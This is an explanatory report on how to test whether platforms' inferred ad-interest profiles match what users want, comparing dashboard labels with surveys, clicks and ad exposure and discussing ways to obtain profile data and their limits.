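# Do inferred ad-interest profiles match what users want? How to test them against surveys and behaviour

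## What an interest profile is and what it can be compared with

An interest profile is the set of topics, brands and activities that an online platform has concluded a user cares about. Most large social networks, search engines and video services earn their money from advertising, and they build profiles so that advertisers can reach people who may want a product. Recommender systems, which choose the posts, videos and groups a person sees, use much of the same information. Each entry in a profile is called an inferred interest because the platform usually infers it from behaviour instead of asking. Many platforms show users some of these entries on an ad dashboard, a settings page that research papers often call an ad preference manager.

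Inferences can be wrong. Someone who reads about cruises for a week may want to take one, or may be booking one for a parent. To measure how often a platform's inferences are right, a researcher has to compare the profile with other evidence about the same person, and the result depends a good deal on which evidence they use.

### From activity to label

Platforms typically ask for a few facts at registration, such as age and gender. They infer interests from activity on the platform and sometimes outside it. *Overprofiling Analysis on Major Internet Players* (Caravaca, González-Cabañas and colleagues, 2024) describes how this works on four large advertising platforms. Facebook uses the pages a person follows, the posts they like and what they comment on or share. Twitter (now X) keeps a list of general interests. It also lets advertisers target keywords, which it attaches to people who interact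 with a post containing the word. LinkedIn also infers interests, in addition to keeping a list of skills that members enter themselves.

Meta (2025), which owns Facebook and Instagram, gives a simple example of how activity becomes an interest label. If a person chats about hiking with the company's assistant, Meta AI, Meta may conclude that they are interested in hiking, just as it would if they had liked a hiking page. It may then show them hiking groups, friends' posts about trails or ads for boots. The company announced that such chats would influence ads and recommendations in most regions from 16 December 2025. It does not use some topics, including health, religion and political views, to select ads.

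Users' settings also affect their profiles, so two people with identical habits can end up with different ones. Google, for example, lets people stop it from using their YouTube history, their activity on sites and apps, or the areas where they have used its services.

Much of the data behind an interest profile comes from outside the platform. In December 2020 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer-protection and competition regulator, ordered nine social media and video companies to describe their data practices. The FTC's *Examining the Data Practices of Social Media and Video Streaming Services* (2024) gives the example of an app for finding prescription medicines. The app's owner installs a platform's pixel, a piece of code that sends the platform information about what people do in the app, and can then advertise to those people on the platform. Some of the nine companies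 also held interest categories from outside data sets, and those companies could not fully account for all the attributes they had.

Data brokers, firms that collect and sell information about people, also build interest profiles. *Quantity vs. Quality* (Bashir, Farooq and colleagues, 2019) reports that BlueKai, a broker that Oracle bought in 2014, combined web tracking with data from banks, loyalty cards and other brokers. BlueKai's labels included "Halloween Buyers" and "Summer Olympics Enthusiast", while Facebook's ranged from "Education" to "Steak sauce" and "Mid-City New Orleans". Facebook briefly explained why it had listed each interest, for example because the user had liked a page or clicked an ad, so the list mixed deliberate choices with passing ones.

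This variety makes profiles harder to test. An interest in cricket has a fairly clear meaning, but an interest in Toshiba could mean owning one of the company's laptops, wanting one or having read some business news. Labels also appear and disappear over time, so a profile collected in March is a poor match for a survey answered in September.

### From label to ad

*Discrimination through optimization* (Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues, 2019) divides the rest of the path into ad creation and ad delivery. During creation, the advertiser supplies the text and images, says how much it will pay, and selects an audience, the users eligible to see the ad. It can choose people by interest label, but it can also choose them by age or location, upload a list of its customers, or ask for people who resemble those customers.

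The same two interests can select different audiences on different platforms. Caravaca and colleagues found that advertisers on Facebook and LinkedIn could combine interests to narrow the audience, while on Twitter a person with any one of the chosen interests qualified. An ad aimed at football and cooking could therefore be limited to people interested in both on Facebook or LinkedIn, but on Twitter its audience would include people interested in only one.

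Delivery is the platform's choice of which eligible users actually receive the ad. Whenever there is space for an ad on someone's screen, the platform holds an automatic auction among the ads whose audience includes that person. Instagram describes a total value score with three main ingredients:

- the advertiser's bid;
- the estimated action rate, a prediction of how likely this person is to do what the advertiser wants, such as visiting a website or installing an app;
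- the quality of the ad, judged partly from whether other people have hidden it.

The platform shows the ad with the highest score, which may not be the one with the highest bid. Ali and colleagues note that platforms also spread an advertiser's budget over time and avoid repeatedly showing one person ads from the same advertiser. So two people can have the same football label and belong to the same audience, yet only one of them ever sees the ad for football boots. Rival advertisers may have bid more for the other person, or the platform's models may have predicted that this person would ignore the ad.

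Those models use more than readable labels. In *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments* (2025), Burtch, Moakler and colleagues, several of whom work at Meta, describe a user embedding that the company uses to rank ads. The embedding is a list of 72 numbers that summarises a large amount of information about a user, such as pages liked and ads clicked. Because of those numbers, a person can receive well-chosen cycling ads without having a cycling label. A wrong label may also do little harm if the ranking model gives it little weight.

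Recent changes have further weakened the link between interest labels and ads. Advantage+, Meta's set of automated advertising tools, has an audience option that treats the interests an advertiser enters as suggestions (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining Advantage+*). According to Meta's documentation page *Advantage+ audience*, updated in June 2026, the delivery system may search beyond the chosen audience but must still respect location, minimum age, language and any customer lists the advertiser has excluded. The option is on by default for new groups of ads when the advertiser leaves the main targeting settings open or marks them as flexible. Meta's *Advantage Targeting* lists many campaign goals, including clicks and app installs, for which Meta turns on expansion beyond the advertiser's detailed targeting choices.

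An ad may also have nothing to do with a profile. Google's *How personalized ads work* gives the example of a restaurant's lunch offer that appears because it is noon where the user is. Someone who saw only the ad might wrongly conclude that Google had listed restaurants among the user's interests.

### Four records about one person

The path just described leaves several kinds of evidence behind, and a survey can add one more. A test can use four records.

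Researchers test the inferred profile, which they usually read from an ad dashboard. The dashboard may leave out information the platform has or uses.

The person's own answers are evidence of stated preference, meaning what people say they like or want when asked. Answers can reveal interests that leave little trace online. For example, a keen cyclist who bought a bicycle years ago may never have searched for one. But answers depend on memory, the wording of the question, what people are willing to admit and what "interested" means to them, since someone can love rock music and not want to see ads for concert tickets.

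Behaviour, such as clicks, viewing and purchases, is evidence of revealed preference, meaning what a person's choices suggest they like or want. It does not rely on the person's memory or candour, but its meaning is often uncertain, because people click by accident, search for things at work and lend their tablets to their children. If the platform built the profile from the same clicks that the researcher later uses to check it, agreement shows only that the platform turned clicks into labels correctly, not that the labels describe what the person wants.

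Exposure is the record of the ads or items the platform showed someone, whether or not they responded. It is weak evidence of what the person wants, because it reflects budgets, rival bids, the time of day and the ranking model as well as the profile. Researchers still need it, because without it they can't tell whether someone didn't click on cycling ads because they weren't interested or because they were never shown any.

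Researchers can collect all four from the same people, at least roughly. Bashir and colleagues built a browser extension that collected participants' profiles from four companies and their browsing and search history for the previous 100 days. Participants then rated a sample of their inferred interests and said whether they remembered seeing ads on those subjects. Memory is an imperfect substitute for a log of ads. Caravaca and colleagues developed an extension that recorded many ads directly, though not Google's.

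### Precision and recall for one user

With a profile and a standard to judge it by, two simple fractions describe how well they match. Precision is the share of inferred interests that are correct by the chosen standard. Recall is the share of the person's real interests, by the same standard, that the profile contains. If P is the set of interests in the profile and S the set of interests according to the standard, then:

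precision = (number of interests in both P and S) ÷ (number in P)

recall = (number of interests in both P and S) ÷ (number in S)

A hypothetical user's profile contains football, cooking, cruises and rock music. In a survey, they name cooking, cycling and rock music as their interests. Over the following month, they click on items about cooking and football.

| Interest | In the profile | Named in the survey | Clicked |
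|---|---|---|---|
| Football | Yes | No | Yes |
| Cooking | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cruises | Yes | No | No |
| Rock | Yes | Yes | No |
| Cycling | No | Yes | No |

Two of the four labels (cooking and rock) match the survey, so precision is 2/4. The profile contains two of the three interests the person named, so recall is 2/3. Two of the four labels also match the clicks, so precision is again 2/4, but recall rises to 2/2 because the profile contains both subjects the person clicked on.

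The precision figures are equal, but rock is correct and football is a mistake according to the survey, while the reverse is true according to the clicks. The higher recall against clicks does not show that the platform understands this person better, because the clicks contain no sign of cycling and the profile is therefore not penalised for missing it. Whether the survey or the clicks should count as the truth is disputed, and a precision or recall figure means little unless the researcher says which one it was measured against.

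Precision and recall also have to be read together. If the platform adds 16 labels to this profile and one happens to be cycling, recall against the survey rises to 3/3 but precision falls to 3/20. A platform can reach perfect recall by giving everybody every label. It can also protect its precision by assigning only the one or two labels it is most certain of, but it will then miss most of what people care about.

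### Who needs the answer

An advertiser who pays to reach people interested in cruises wants to know how many of them would consider taking one. Precision is still correct assignments divided by all assignments, but here it is calculated across everyone who shares a label rather than across one person's labels. Advertisers have plenty of figures on how ads perform, such as the cost of each click, but Caravaca and colleagues found no standard way to audit the profiles used to target them. Click figures are a poor substitute for an audit, since a disappointing campaign may have used a dull ad or reached the wrong people.

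A wrong label can give users useless ads or leave an unwelcome conclusion about them in a company's files. A long profile also makes it easier to single out the person it belongs to. Some dashboards let users remove some labels, but very few of the nine companies in the FTC's inquiry explicitly offered users in the United States a way to correct everything the company held about them.

Data-protection authorities have a legal reason to ask whether interest profiles are accurate. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right to have inaccurate personal data corrected. Its data-minimisation principle also requires personal data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for its purpose. Caravaca and colleagues argue that assigning people many irrelevant interests does not fit this principle, because those labels do not help to deliver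 relevant ads. High precision would not by itself settle the legal question, because an entirely accurate profile can still contain more than the purpose requires.

The accuracy of labels also matters to researchers who use them as data. The tools in which advertisers set up campaigns often estimate how many people in an area have a certain interest. This estimate counts the people with the label, so a researcher who uses it as the number of cricket followers in a city can be wrong. The estimate divided by the true number of followers equals recall divided by precision. Suppose a city has 1,000 cricket followers, and the platform gives the label to 500 of them and to 1,500 other people. Recall is 1/2, precision is 1/4, and the estimate of 2,000 is twice the true figure. If the platform had mislabelled only 500 other people, the estimate would have been correct, even though half of the people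 with the label did not follow cricket.

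## Deciding what counts as a match

Nobody can calculate precision or recall without first deciding what makes a label correct. People who call an interest profile accurate may mean any of five things:

- factual truth: the label states a fact about the person, and the fact is right;
- declared interest: the person says they are interested in the subject;
- ad usefulness: the person finds ads on the subject useful;
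- action: the person acts on the interest, for example by clicking, watching or buying;
- considered endorsement: on reflection, the person would be glad to see more of the subject.

Bashir and colleagues found "Celebrities and Entertainment News" among the ten most frequent labels in their participants' Google profiles. Someone with this label might open celebrity gossip most evenings and wish they didn't. The label is correct if we judge it by what they do, but wrong if we judge it by what they would endorse on reflection.

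The other standards give less certain answers. Factual truth suits labels such as "married" or "homeowner", which also appear in interest profiles and could be checked against a document. No document records whether someone is interested in celebrities. The label is true if it means only that the person reads about them, but if it means that the person cares about them, the researcher needs another standard. In a survey, the reader might deny the interest out of embarrassment, or might admit it, since people can find a subject interesting and still wish they spent less time on it. An ad for a gossip magazine would probably annoy this reader, but one for a favourite actor's new film might be welcome.

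### The case for judging by choices

Economics offers an argument for treating action as the standard. In its simplest version, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences, a person finds X at least as good as Y if they choose X from a set of options that also contains Y. On this view, someone who opens a gossip story when a science story is next to it has revealed that they like gossip at least as much. The reason to trust choices over survey answers is that people give up money, time or another option when they choose, but usually give up nothing when they answer. *How are Preferences Revealed?* (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2008) gives this as the reason economists have traditionally rejected self-reports as "cheap talk".

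The argument is much stronger for purchases than for clicks. Someone who pays for a cruise has given up a lot of money, but a click takes about as much effort as ticking a box on a questionnaire.

Still, even choices that take little effort contain information about what people want. In *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (2026), 77% of the 698 users said they liked the category of news they clicked most. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) describes a large field experiment in which Donnelly and colleagues estimated that personalised rankings left consumers substantially better off than a uniform ranking based on bestsellers, although the gains were uneven.

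For choices to settle the matter, however, people must also know their options, choose deliberately and have stable tastes.

On a feed or a search page, people mostly know about the options near the top. *The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2023) describes position bias, the tendency to click highly ranked search results even when lower ones answer the query better. It adds that people try too few new things, so their past choices understate how much they like variety. People may also misunderstand the options they see. Beshears and colleagues report that new credit-card customers paid four times as much in fees as experienced ones, presumably because they had not yet learned how to avoid them. For the same reason, a first purchase in an unfamiliar category is weaker evidence of an interest than a fifth purchase.

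Many apparent choices are defaults that people never changed. Beshears and colleagues describe four companies that changed the default in their retirement savings plans. When employees had to opt in, between 25% and 43% had joined six months after being hired. When the company enrolled them automatically and let them opt out, between 86% and 96% were members at the same point. Employees' wish to save probably didn't vary that much with the form. Ad dashboards have the same problem, because a user who has never removed the label "cruises" may agree with it or may never have opened the page.

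How quickly people respond matters too. Kleinberg and Mullainathan discuss an audit of Facebook by Agan and colleagues, which compared the ranking of friend suggestions, which people respond to fairly deliberately, with the ranking of posts in the feed, where they react more automatically. In the United States, the feed ranked posts by friends of another race lower, even after allowing for the user's interest in the content. In India, it ranked posts by Hindu users' Muslim friends lower. Yet when the researchers asked people which posts they wanted to see, they valued posts by friends inside and outside their own group about equally. The friend suggestions did not show the same pattern. The two systems differ in more than speed, but in a laboratory experiment with a simplified recommender, time pressure also seemed to increase the bias.

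Tastes are not especially stable either. Beshears and colleagues give the example of someone who counts anything in the future at half its value. A task will take this person 4 units of effort and bring 6 units of benefit one period later. Well in advance, both are in the future, so the task is worth −2 + 3 = 1 and the person plans to do it. When the time comes, the effort counts in full, the task is worth −4 + 3 = −1, and they put it off. Their plans and actions reveal opposite preferences, even though the task hasn't changed. Tastes can also change permanently, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists habit and imitation among the explanations researchers have offered. A click from last spring may therefore reflect a real interest that the user no longer has.

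The three premises therefore hold much better for some actions than for others, so a researcher can compare quick behaviour with slow behaviour. Kleinberg and Mullainathan suggest that clicking may be fairly automatic, while finishing an article or commenting on it may be more deliberate. If gossip attracts many clicks but few people finish the stories, its clicks deserve less weight. The slower measures are still biased, though less so, and they produce less data.

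### How engagement can rise while satisfaction falls

Kleinberg and Mullainathan imagine a smart pantry that restocks whatever its owner eats. It never runs out of milk. But the owner, who can't resist Doritos, used to keep only small bags in the house, and the pantry gradually replaces them with large ones. It stocks what the owner will eat, which is different from what the owner wants.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, turned this kind of conflict into a mathematical model. They assume that the platform sincerely wants to make its users happy but can observe only engagement, which in the model means the number of items a person consumes in a session. Each user has an impulsive side and a thoughtful side, and the model treats the thoughtful side's preferences as the person's real ones. A session works as follows:

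1. The thoughtful side decides whether to visit at all. It takes into account that the impulsive side may keep the user there too long.
2. Each item has an average value v to the thoughtful side. It also uses up time that would have been worth W elsewhere.
3. After each item, the thoughtful side wants to continue with probability q. Otherwise it is done, and further items have no value to it.
4. Each item also has a probability p of gripping the impulsive side. When that happens, the user goes straight on to the next item, whatever the thoughtful side wants. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the "moreishness" of the content.
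5. If the item does not grip the impulsive side, the thoughtful side regains control and can leave.

On average, the thoughtful side wants 1 ÷ (1 − q) items, and each gives it a net value of v − W. After that the impulsive side adds an average of p ÷ (1 − p) items, and each costs the user W. So, for someone who visits:

expected engagement = 1 ÷ (1 − q) + p ÷ (1 − p)

expected net value = (v − W) ÷ (1 − q) − pW ÷ (1 − p)

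If the expected net value is negative, the person stays away and both figures are zero. With v = 2, W = 1 and q = 0.8, the thoughtful side wants five items on average, and greater moreishness has these effects:

| Moreishness (p) | Unwanted items | Engagement | Net value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 9 | 1 |
| 0.9 | User stays away | 0 | 0 |

As p rises from 0 to 0.8, engagement increases from five items to nine while the value of the session falls from 5 to 1. A platform that measured only session length would see steady improvement until the user suddenly quit.

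Engagement could also have reached nine because the user wanted nine items. This happens if p is 0 and q rises to 8/9, and the session is then worth 9 to them. The platform sees the same average session length in both cases. For the same reason, a long record of gossip clicks cannot by itself show whether someone loves gossip or struggles to stop reading it.

Kleinberg and colleagues prove that maximising engagement comes close to maximising users' satisfaction when no content is very moreish and all content has roughly equal value. If moreish items are also the ones users value more, engagement and satisfaction may rise together for a while before they diverge. They can also diverge without any impulsiveness on the user's part, for example when a platform offers a long series of instructional videos to someone who needed one short one.

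A platform needs evidence from outside its session logs to tell these situations apart. It can survey people after their visits to see whether longer sessions leave them more satisfied, or ask how long they had meant to stay. It can also suggest a break and count how many people leave immediately. In Kleinberg and colleagues' example, if turning on autoplay increases viewing of celebrity gossip much more than viewing of educational science videos, gossip is probably the more moreish of the two. Someone testing interest labels could use the same comparison to decide which subjects' clicks to distrust.

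The model shows what can happen but contains no data on how often it does. It also assumes that users can predict how much they will get out of a visit, and that their preferences on reflection are always right. The second assumption is open to dispute, because some people who disown gossip on reflection may simply enjoy it and feel that they shouldn't. Kleinberg and Mullainathan accept that researchers can never measure a person's true preferences.

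### The case for asking, and its weaknesses

If clicks are ambiguous, researchers can instead ask users what they want. Beshears and colleagues would not take self-reports at face value, but they think economists are wrong to ignore them. Answers contain some information about a person's goals and can help predict later behaviour. People sometimes answer to make an impression, but they also buy things for that reason. Researchers can ask a question at any time, but they can observe behaviour only when the person has a choice to make. For example, a restaurant can record how many courses a diner orders at the table, while a survey can also find out how many the diner was planning on four hours earlier.

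Survey answers can also be wrong. The best-known problem is image management: people may claim to like science and hide their liking for gossip, so a correct label can look like a mistake. People also forget interests, especially occasional ones. Someone who follows the Olympics closely every four years may not think of them when surveyed between Games.

Vague questions cause a different kind of error. "Are you interested in cars?" could refer to motor racing, the car market or plans to replace the family car, so two people with the same habits may answer differently. Asking whether someone expects to buy a car in the next six months removes most of the ambiguity, but it covers less than the label "cars" does.

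Even clear statements of intent can predict behaviour poorly. At one company that Beshears and colleagues describe, two-thirds of survey respondents said they were saving too little. A third of them planned to increase their contributions within two months, but almost none did. An advertiser would conclude that the answers were useless, but someone concerned with the employees' welfare could reply that the answers were right and that inertia had stopped people from acting on them.

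Advertisers also object that people don't yet know all their interests. Bashir and colleagues give the example of someone who does not realise they are interested in a new car until they see an ad for one. This person might reject the label "cars" and still find the ad useful.

For each subject on which participants remembered seeing ads, Bashir and colleagues asked whether those ads had been relevant or useful. Participants were more likely to say yes if they had also said the subject interested them, and they generally did not find ads on low-rated subjects useful. If ads often awakened interests people didn't know they had, participants should have found more of the ads on low-rated subjects useful.

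This reply is reasonable, but it doesn't fully answer the objection. Participants could judge only the ads they remembered, and they gave both ratings in the same survey, so they may have tried to be consistent. Also, if an ad had made someone interested in cars a month before the survey, they would have reported that interest, and the label would have seemed correct all along. A better test would ask about interests before the ads appear and about the ads' usefulness afterwards.

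Considered endorsement is meant to keep the advantages of asking users while removing some of the errors. In a demanding philosophical version, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Arneson defines ideally considered preferences as those a person would have after thorough deliberation "with full pertinent information, in a calm mood" and without errors of reasoning. *A defence of informed preference satisfaction theories of welfare* argues that economists are justified in using informed preferences to measure how well off people are.

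A survey can't create those conditions, but it can come closer than a feed does. Researchers can ask the question outside the feed, show examples of what "more gossip" would mean, and repeat the question a few weeks later. They can also require a yes or no for each label, so that nobody endorses a label just by leaving it unchanged. Even then, people may not answer with their own welfare in mind. Someone might want more news about a distant war because they think they ought to know about it, even though it makes them miserable.

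### An experiment with eight posts and ten coins

Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, measured quick reactions and considered answers in the same people. They ran the study in October and December 2024 with people in the United States aged 18 to 24 who used social media for news at least a few times a week.

Participants first had one minute to scroll through a mock feed of eight real Facebook posts and respond as they normally would. Four posts came from what the researchers classed as high-quality sources: a trustworthy news outlet, a fact-checker and two science publications. The other four came from an untrustworthy outlet, a conspiracy source and two strongly partisan pages, one for each main party. The researchers measured revealed preference by counting how many times each participant engaged with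 each type of post.

The same people then saw eight different posts from the same categories and divided ten coins among them according to how much similar content they wanted in their ideal feed. They had to use all ten, so they could not simply approve of everything. The researchers avoided labels such as "divisive content", which might have prompted people to give respectable answers.

A participant had a gap if they engaged with a low-quality category to which they gave no more than one coin (a tenth of their ideal feed). This definition includes people who click on things they don't want, but not people who fail to click on things they do want. It is also easy to meet, since a single hurried, stray tap could be enough.

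Forty-eight people started the survey and 20 remained in the final sample. Some of the others failed an attention check, declined the follow-up interview or did not turn up. The researchers also removed four people who showed no gap, because they wanted to interview people who had one.

The 20 participants gave significantly more coins to high-quality sources, but their engagement showed no such preference. One participant described the likely consequence on a real platform, saying that their feed filled up with conspiracy posts after they liked just one.

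In hour-long interviews, participants then built an ideal news feed for one of three fictional people, using 15 new posts. Kim and colleagues compared these feeds with one that ranked the posts by their original engagement on Facebook. The participants' feeds resembled that ranking even less than randomly ordered feeds did, but four participants produced feeds close to it. Two of them had chosen to think like a social media company. The other two sincerely wanted trustworthy news but could not tell which outlets were reliable, so their feeds did not match their stated preference.

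To check the coin allocations, the researchers compared each person's allocation with the feed that person later built. The allocation resembled this feed more than it resembled the engagement ranking. This is some evidence that the coins measured a lasting view, although both tasks asked for considered judgements and participants built the feeds for somebody else.

The study can't show how common gaps are, because the analysis included only people selected for having one. With only 20 people, chance might explain the lack of a clear preference in their clicks. Kim and colleagues warn that the mock feeds were much simpler than real ones and that the findings may not extend to other age groups.

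The study also measured the quality of sources, while most interest labels describe subjects. Someone who clicks on a partisan rant about an election but would rather have read a careful report has still shown an interest in politics. The label "politics" would be correct, and the platform's mistake would be in what it showed them next.

### Choosing a claim for each purpose

The right standard depends on how the result will be used. Whether customers are proud of liking cruises matters to a researcher studying regret, but an advertiser selling cruises can reasonably ignore it. For ad sales, ad usefulness is a helpful second measure because it can reveal a bad match before anyone has had time to buy. For legal accuracy, the researcher has to decide what the label means before checking it, which is the hardest part for many interest labels.

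| Purpose | Claim to test | Suitable evidence | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ad sales | Action, supported by ad usefulness | Purchases or serious enquiries | Counting accidental clicks as interest |
| User control | Declared interest | A yes or no from the user for each label | Treating labels that users never removed as approved |
| Legal accuracy | Factual truth | Records or direct questions about the stated fact | Testing a label that has no agreed factual meaning |
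| Welfare | Considered endorsement | Calm answers, away from the feed and repeated later | Mistaking a respectable answer for a sincere one |

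## Obtaining the inferred profile

Only the platform holds a user's whole interest profile, so an outside tester works with a partial copy. Testers can get one by reading the ad dashboard, running a browser extension, making a legal request for the data, asking users to donate their data, or getting access from inside the company. A label missing from one source may be present in another.

### Dashboards and browser extensions

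The cheapest method is to ask people to open their ad dashboard and copy or photograph it. This needs no software, and participants can see exactly what they are sharing. They can also hide labels that embarrass them, which protects their privacy but removes those labels from the test. Long lists are a problem, as the median participant in Caravaca and colleagues' study had 317 interests on Facebook alone.

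A browser extension copies the lists automatically. Caravaca and colleagues built one that requested the Facebook and Google interest pages and extracted the labels, read Twitter's page in a new tab, and downloaded LinkedIn's list as a structured data file. It also collected the platforms' explanations of why people had received particular ads. An extension can do this many times a day without interrupting participants, but it may stop working when a platform redesigns a page.

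The 154 participants spent between 40 minutes and an hour on the study and received £6.80 each on average, or roughly £1,050 in total. That doesn't include the larger job of writing the software and getting it through the Chrome Web Store's checks.

Software that can read someone's accounts also requires more careful consent than a photograph does. Caravaca and colleagues' extension collected nothing until participants confirmed that they were adults and accepted the terms, and the data protection officer at the researchers' institution reviewed the study. In *Analysis of Google Ads Settings Over Time*, Reitinger, Wen and colleagues (2023) went further with an extension that used participants' own computers to classify the pages they visited and sent the researchers partly redacted data.

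Many people refuse or are unable to take part in studies that collect profiles through a browser extension. Farke and Golla (2023) recruited 318 people in the United States for *How Does Connecting Online Activities to Advertising Inferences Impact Privacy Perceptions?* Forty-one did not consent or had the wrong browser or device, 19 would not log in to Google, and the extension failed to fetch data for nine. 235 people finished, and 170 of them had enough usable data. Because 37 of those 170 had turned ad personalisation off, the researchers had interest lists for only 133 people, or 42% of those recruited. People who refuse extensions or turn off personalisation probably care more about privacy than average, and a precision figure from such a study does not cover them.

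### Legal requests and donated data

The GDPR entitles people in the European Union to a copy of the personal data a company holds about them, normally within a month. Platforms usually respond with a data export, a set of files that many papers call a data download package. The export requires little of the researcher apart from waiting, and it covers activity on phones, which a desktop extension can't record.

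The contents of data exports vary by platform. In *Setting the Course, but Forgetting to Steer*, Karnam, Dash and colleagues (2025) found lists of inferred interests in exports from Instagram and TikTok but not in YouTube's. None of the three exports came with a guide to the files. *How to Drill Into Silos* (2024) found no ad-related data in exports from Google or Apple. LinkedIn's export had a file called "Ad_Targeting", but its entries did not seem to match its column headings.

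Paying for an ad-free subscription can change the profile. Mousavi, Zannettou and colleagues (2026), in *Does Ad-Free Mean Less Data Collection?*, subscribed two of their own accounts to the ad-free versions of Instagram, Facebook and X for a month, and requested exports before, during and after. Facebook's file of ad interests disappeared during the subscription. The files that had disappeared showed little overlap between the before and after exports, which suggests that Meta had deleted the old contents. Another file, which lists categories advertisers can use to reach the person, remained but gained no new entries. A tester who didn't ask about subscriptions could mistake an empty or frozen profile for poor inference.

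Mousavi and colleagues point out that outsiders cannot verify whether a data export is complete. *Qualitative In-Depth Analysis of GDPR Data Subject Access Requests and Responses* (2025) compared companies' responses from 2018 and 2023 and found that Amazon and Apple had left data out of the earlier ones.

Outsiders can at least check the activity records. Karnam and colleagues ran automated accounts that watched and liked videos, then compared each platform's data export with their own logs. TikTok's export contained everything in the log. Instagram's left out the videos watched in its Reels feed but included the accounts' likes on those videos. Instagram's viewing history went back two weeks at most, so anyone who wants to compare its labels with what people watched has to request the data promptly.

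In a data donation, users request their own data exports and pass parts of them to researchers. Researchers can then study real users' profiles instead of their own, but the donated data has the same gaps as the export, and some people will drop out while they wait for their files. Karnam and colleagues paid $5 for the required categories of data and $1 for each optional category. Their donation website removed identifying details before the data left the participant's browser and did not collect private messages.

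Removing names does not make a profile anonymous. Caravaca and colleagues cite earlier research in which four rare interests, or 22 random ones, were enough to single out a Facebook user with 90% probability. In Reitinger and colleagues' sample of Google profiles, 656 of the 939 company names appeared in only one profile. Researchers should therefore store interest lists as personal data and think hard before publishing them, even without names.

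### Access from inside the company

Platform staff and outsiders who work with them can examine internal scores and full activity logs. They can also study everyone who has a label, including people who would never install a browser extension.

Some internal profiles are easy to read. *Fine-Tuned LLM as a Complementary Predictor Improving Ads System* (2026) describes an ad system in which a language model reads a user's profile and behaviour, then writes up to five interests and names 20 advertisers the person is likely to buy from. The model's instructions are to group behaviour into interests and to give less weight to short bursts of activity than to patterns that last several sessions. Someone with access could show people their listed interests and ask whether they are right.

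Outside researchers need the company's permission, and usually a contract, to use its internal logs. Unlike extension users, the people in these logs have not volunteered for a study, so researchers who link survey answers to the logs should tell respondents about the link. The main weakness of this method is that the company decides which tests to run and which results to publish, and outsiders can rarely repeat the tests.

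### Which dashboards exist in late 2026

Many of the pages described in older studies have moved or changed names. Google replaced Ads Settings with My Ad Center in November 2022. According to Meta's *Centralizing Your Apps Settings in Accounts Center* (2023), Facebook's ad preferences moved to Accounts Center, where people manage several Meta accounts together. Meta is now moving people one at a time to a newer system called a Meta Account, so two participants may find the same settings in different places.

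Google has also deprecated the Topics API, as *The Need for a (Research) Sandstorm through the Privacy Sandbox* (2025) notes. This Chrome feature inferred five broad interests a week from a person's browsing. Caravaca and colleagues used a similar method as a benchmark.

Google's *Customize your ads experience* and Meta's *Settings you can manage across your accounts in an Accounts Center* describe those companies' dashboards as of mid-2026. The evidence for the other four platforms is older, so a tester should check that each platform's page still exists before designing a study around it.

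| Platform | What users can see | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Categories used to show ads, plus topics and brands to see more or less of | Google, 2026 |
| Meta | Ad topics, other categories that advertisers can use, and advertisers whose audiences include the user | Meta, 2026 |
| X | A list of interests in the ad settings | Caravaca and colleagues, 2024 |
| LinkedIn | A list of interests in the ad settings | Caravaca and colleagues, 2024 |
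| TikTok | A list of interests in the data export | Karnam and colleagues, 2025 |
| Amazon | An ad preferences page; researchers have also used data that Amazon returned for scripted users | Farke and Golla, 2023 |

Dashboards can mix inferences with other entries. Google describes its Topics and Brands tabs as places to sort through popular topics and brands, so an entry there may be only an option rather than an inference. Google's older page also mixed inferences with facts that users had supplied. Of the 22,661 labels Farke and Golla counted, 20,175 came from activity and 393 were self-reported details such as age and language. Counting self-reported details as inferences would overstate the platform's accuracy.

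A dashboard is also incomplete. According to Google's *Frequently asked questions*, My Ad Center shows only categories used for personalised ads, and Google deletes its information for a category when the user turns that category off. *Echoes of Privacy* (2024) found that edits and deletions appeared on the page immediately. Testers should therefore copy the page before participants edit it.

On Meta's platforms, a user's ad preference in one app may have been set in another. If someone asks for fewer alcohol ads on Facebook and fewer gambling ads on Instagram, then puts both accounts in one Accounts Center, Meta applies both choices to both accounts.

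Even a single company's lists may not be comparable over time. The median participant had 180 Google interests in Farke and Golla's May 2022 study, but 43 in Caravaca and colleagues' later one. The redesign may explain some of the difference, but so may the change in participants, who came from the United States in the earlier study and from 25 countries in the later one.

Some platforms have separate lists for recommendations. Instagram's Your Algorithm shows people the topics Meta's AI has inferred they are interested in, based on recent activity, and lets them add or remove topics. Engadget's *Instagram wants you to personalize your Reels algorithm for 2026* notes that people can't use it to ask for fewer ads. Social Media Today's *Instagram extends Your Algorithm to the main feed* reports that it began as a test for Reels in October 2025, reached the Explore page the following April and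 has since expanded to the main feed. The list of topics is a good source for testing recommendations but a poor substitute for an ad profile.

### Why one snapshot misleads

Caravaca and colleagues collected each profile once, assuming it would stay mostly the same for a week or a month. In late 2022, Reitinger and colleagues tested how stable Google's profiles were. For a week, their extension fetched each participant's Ads Settings page after every fifth web page the participant visited. This produced 46,457 fetches from 158 people, an average of almost 300 each.

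Only two people had the same number of labels throughout the week. The median participant's total changed 28 times, and for a quarter of participants it changed at least 44 times. These figures understate the turnover, because replacing one label with another leaves the total the same. Some of the changes seemed to follow the pages people had just visited. Google even listed two participants as female on some fetches and male on others.

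Participants gained 12,489 new attributes in total, 87% of which were interests. The rest were companies, locations, demographic labels and videos. For the median participant, the attributes added during the week equalled about a third of the number on the first fetch. At that rate, someone who started with 200 would have had about 268 different attributes over the week, though not all at once, because Google also removed some.

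Broad interests changed less than specific ones. Of the new interests, 69% fell within a category or subcategory already in the person's profile, as when Google added genetics to a profile that contained neuroscience. Caravaca and colleagues' assumption may therefore be reasonable for broad interests such as science, but it is much weaker for specific ones such as genetics.

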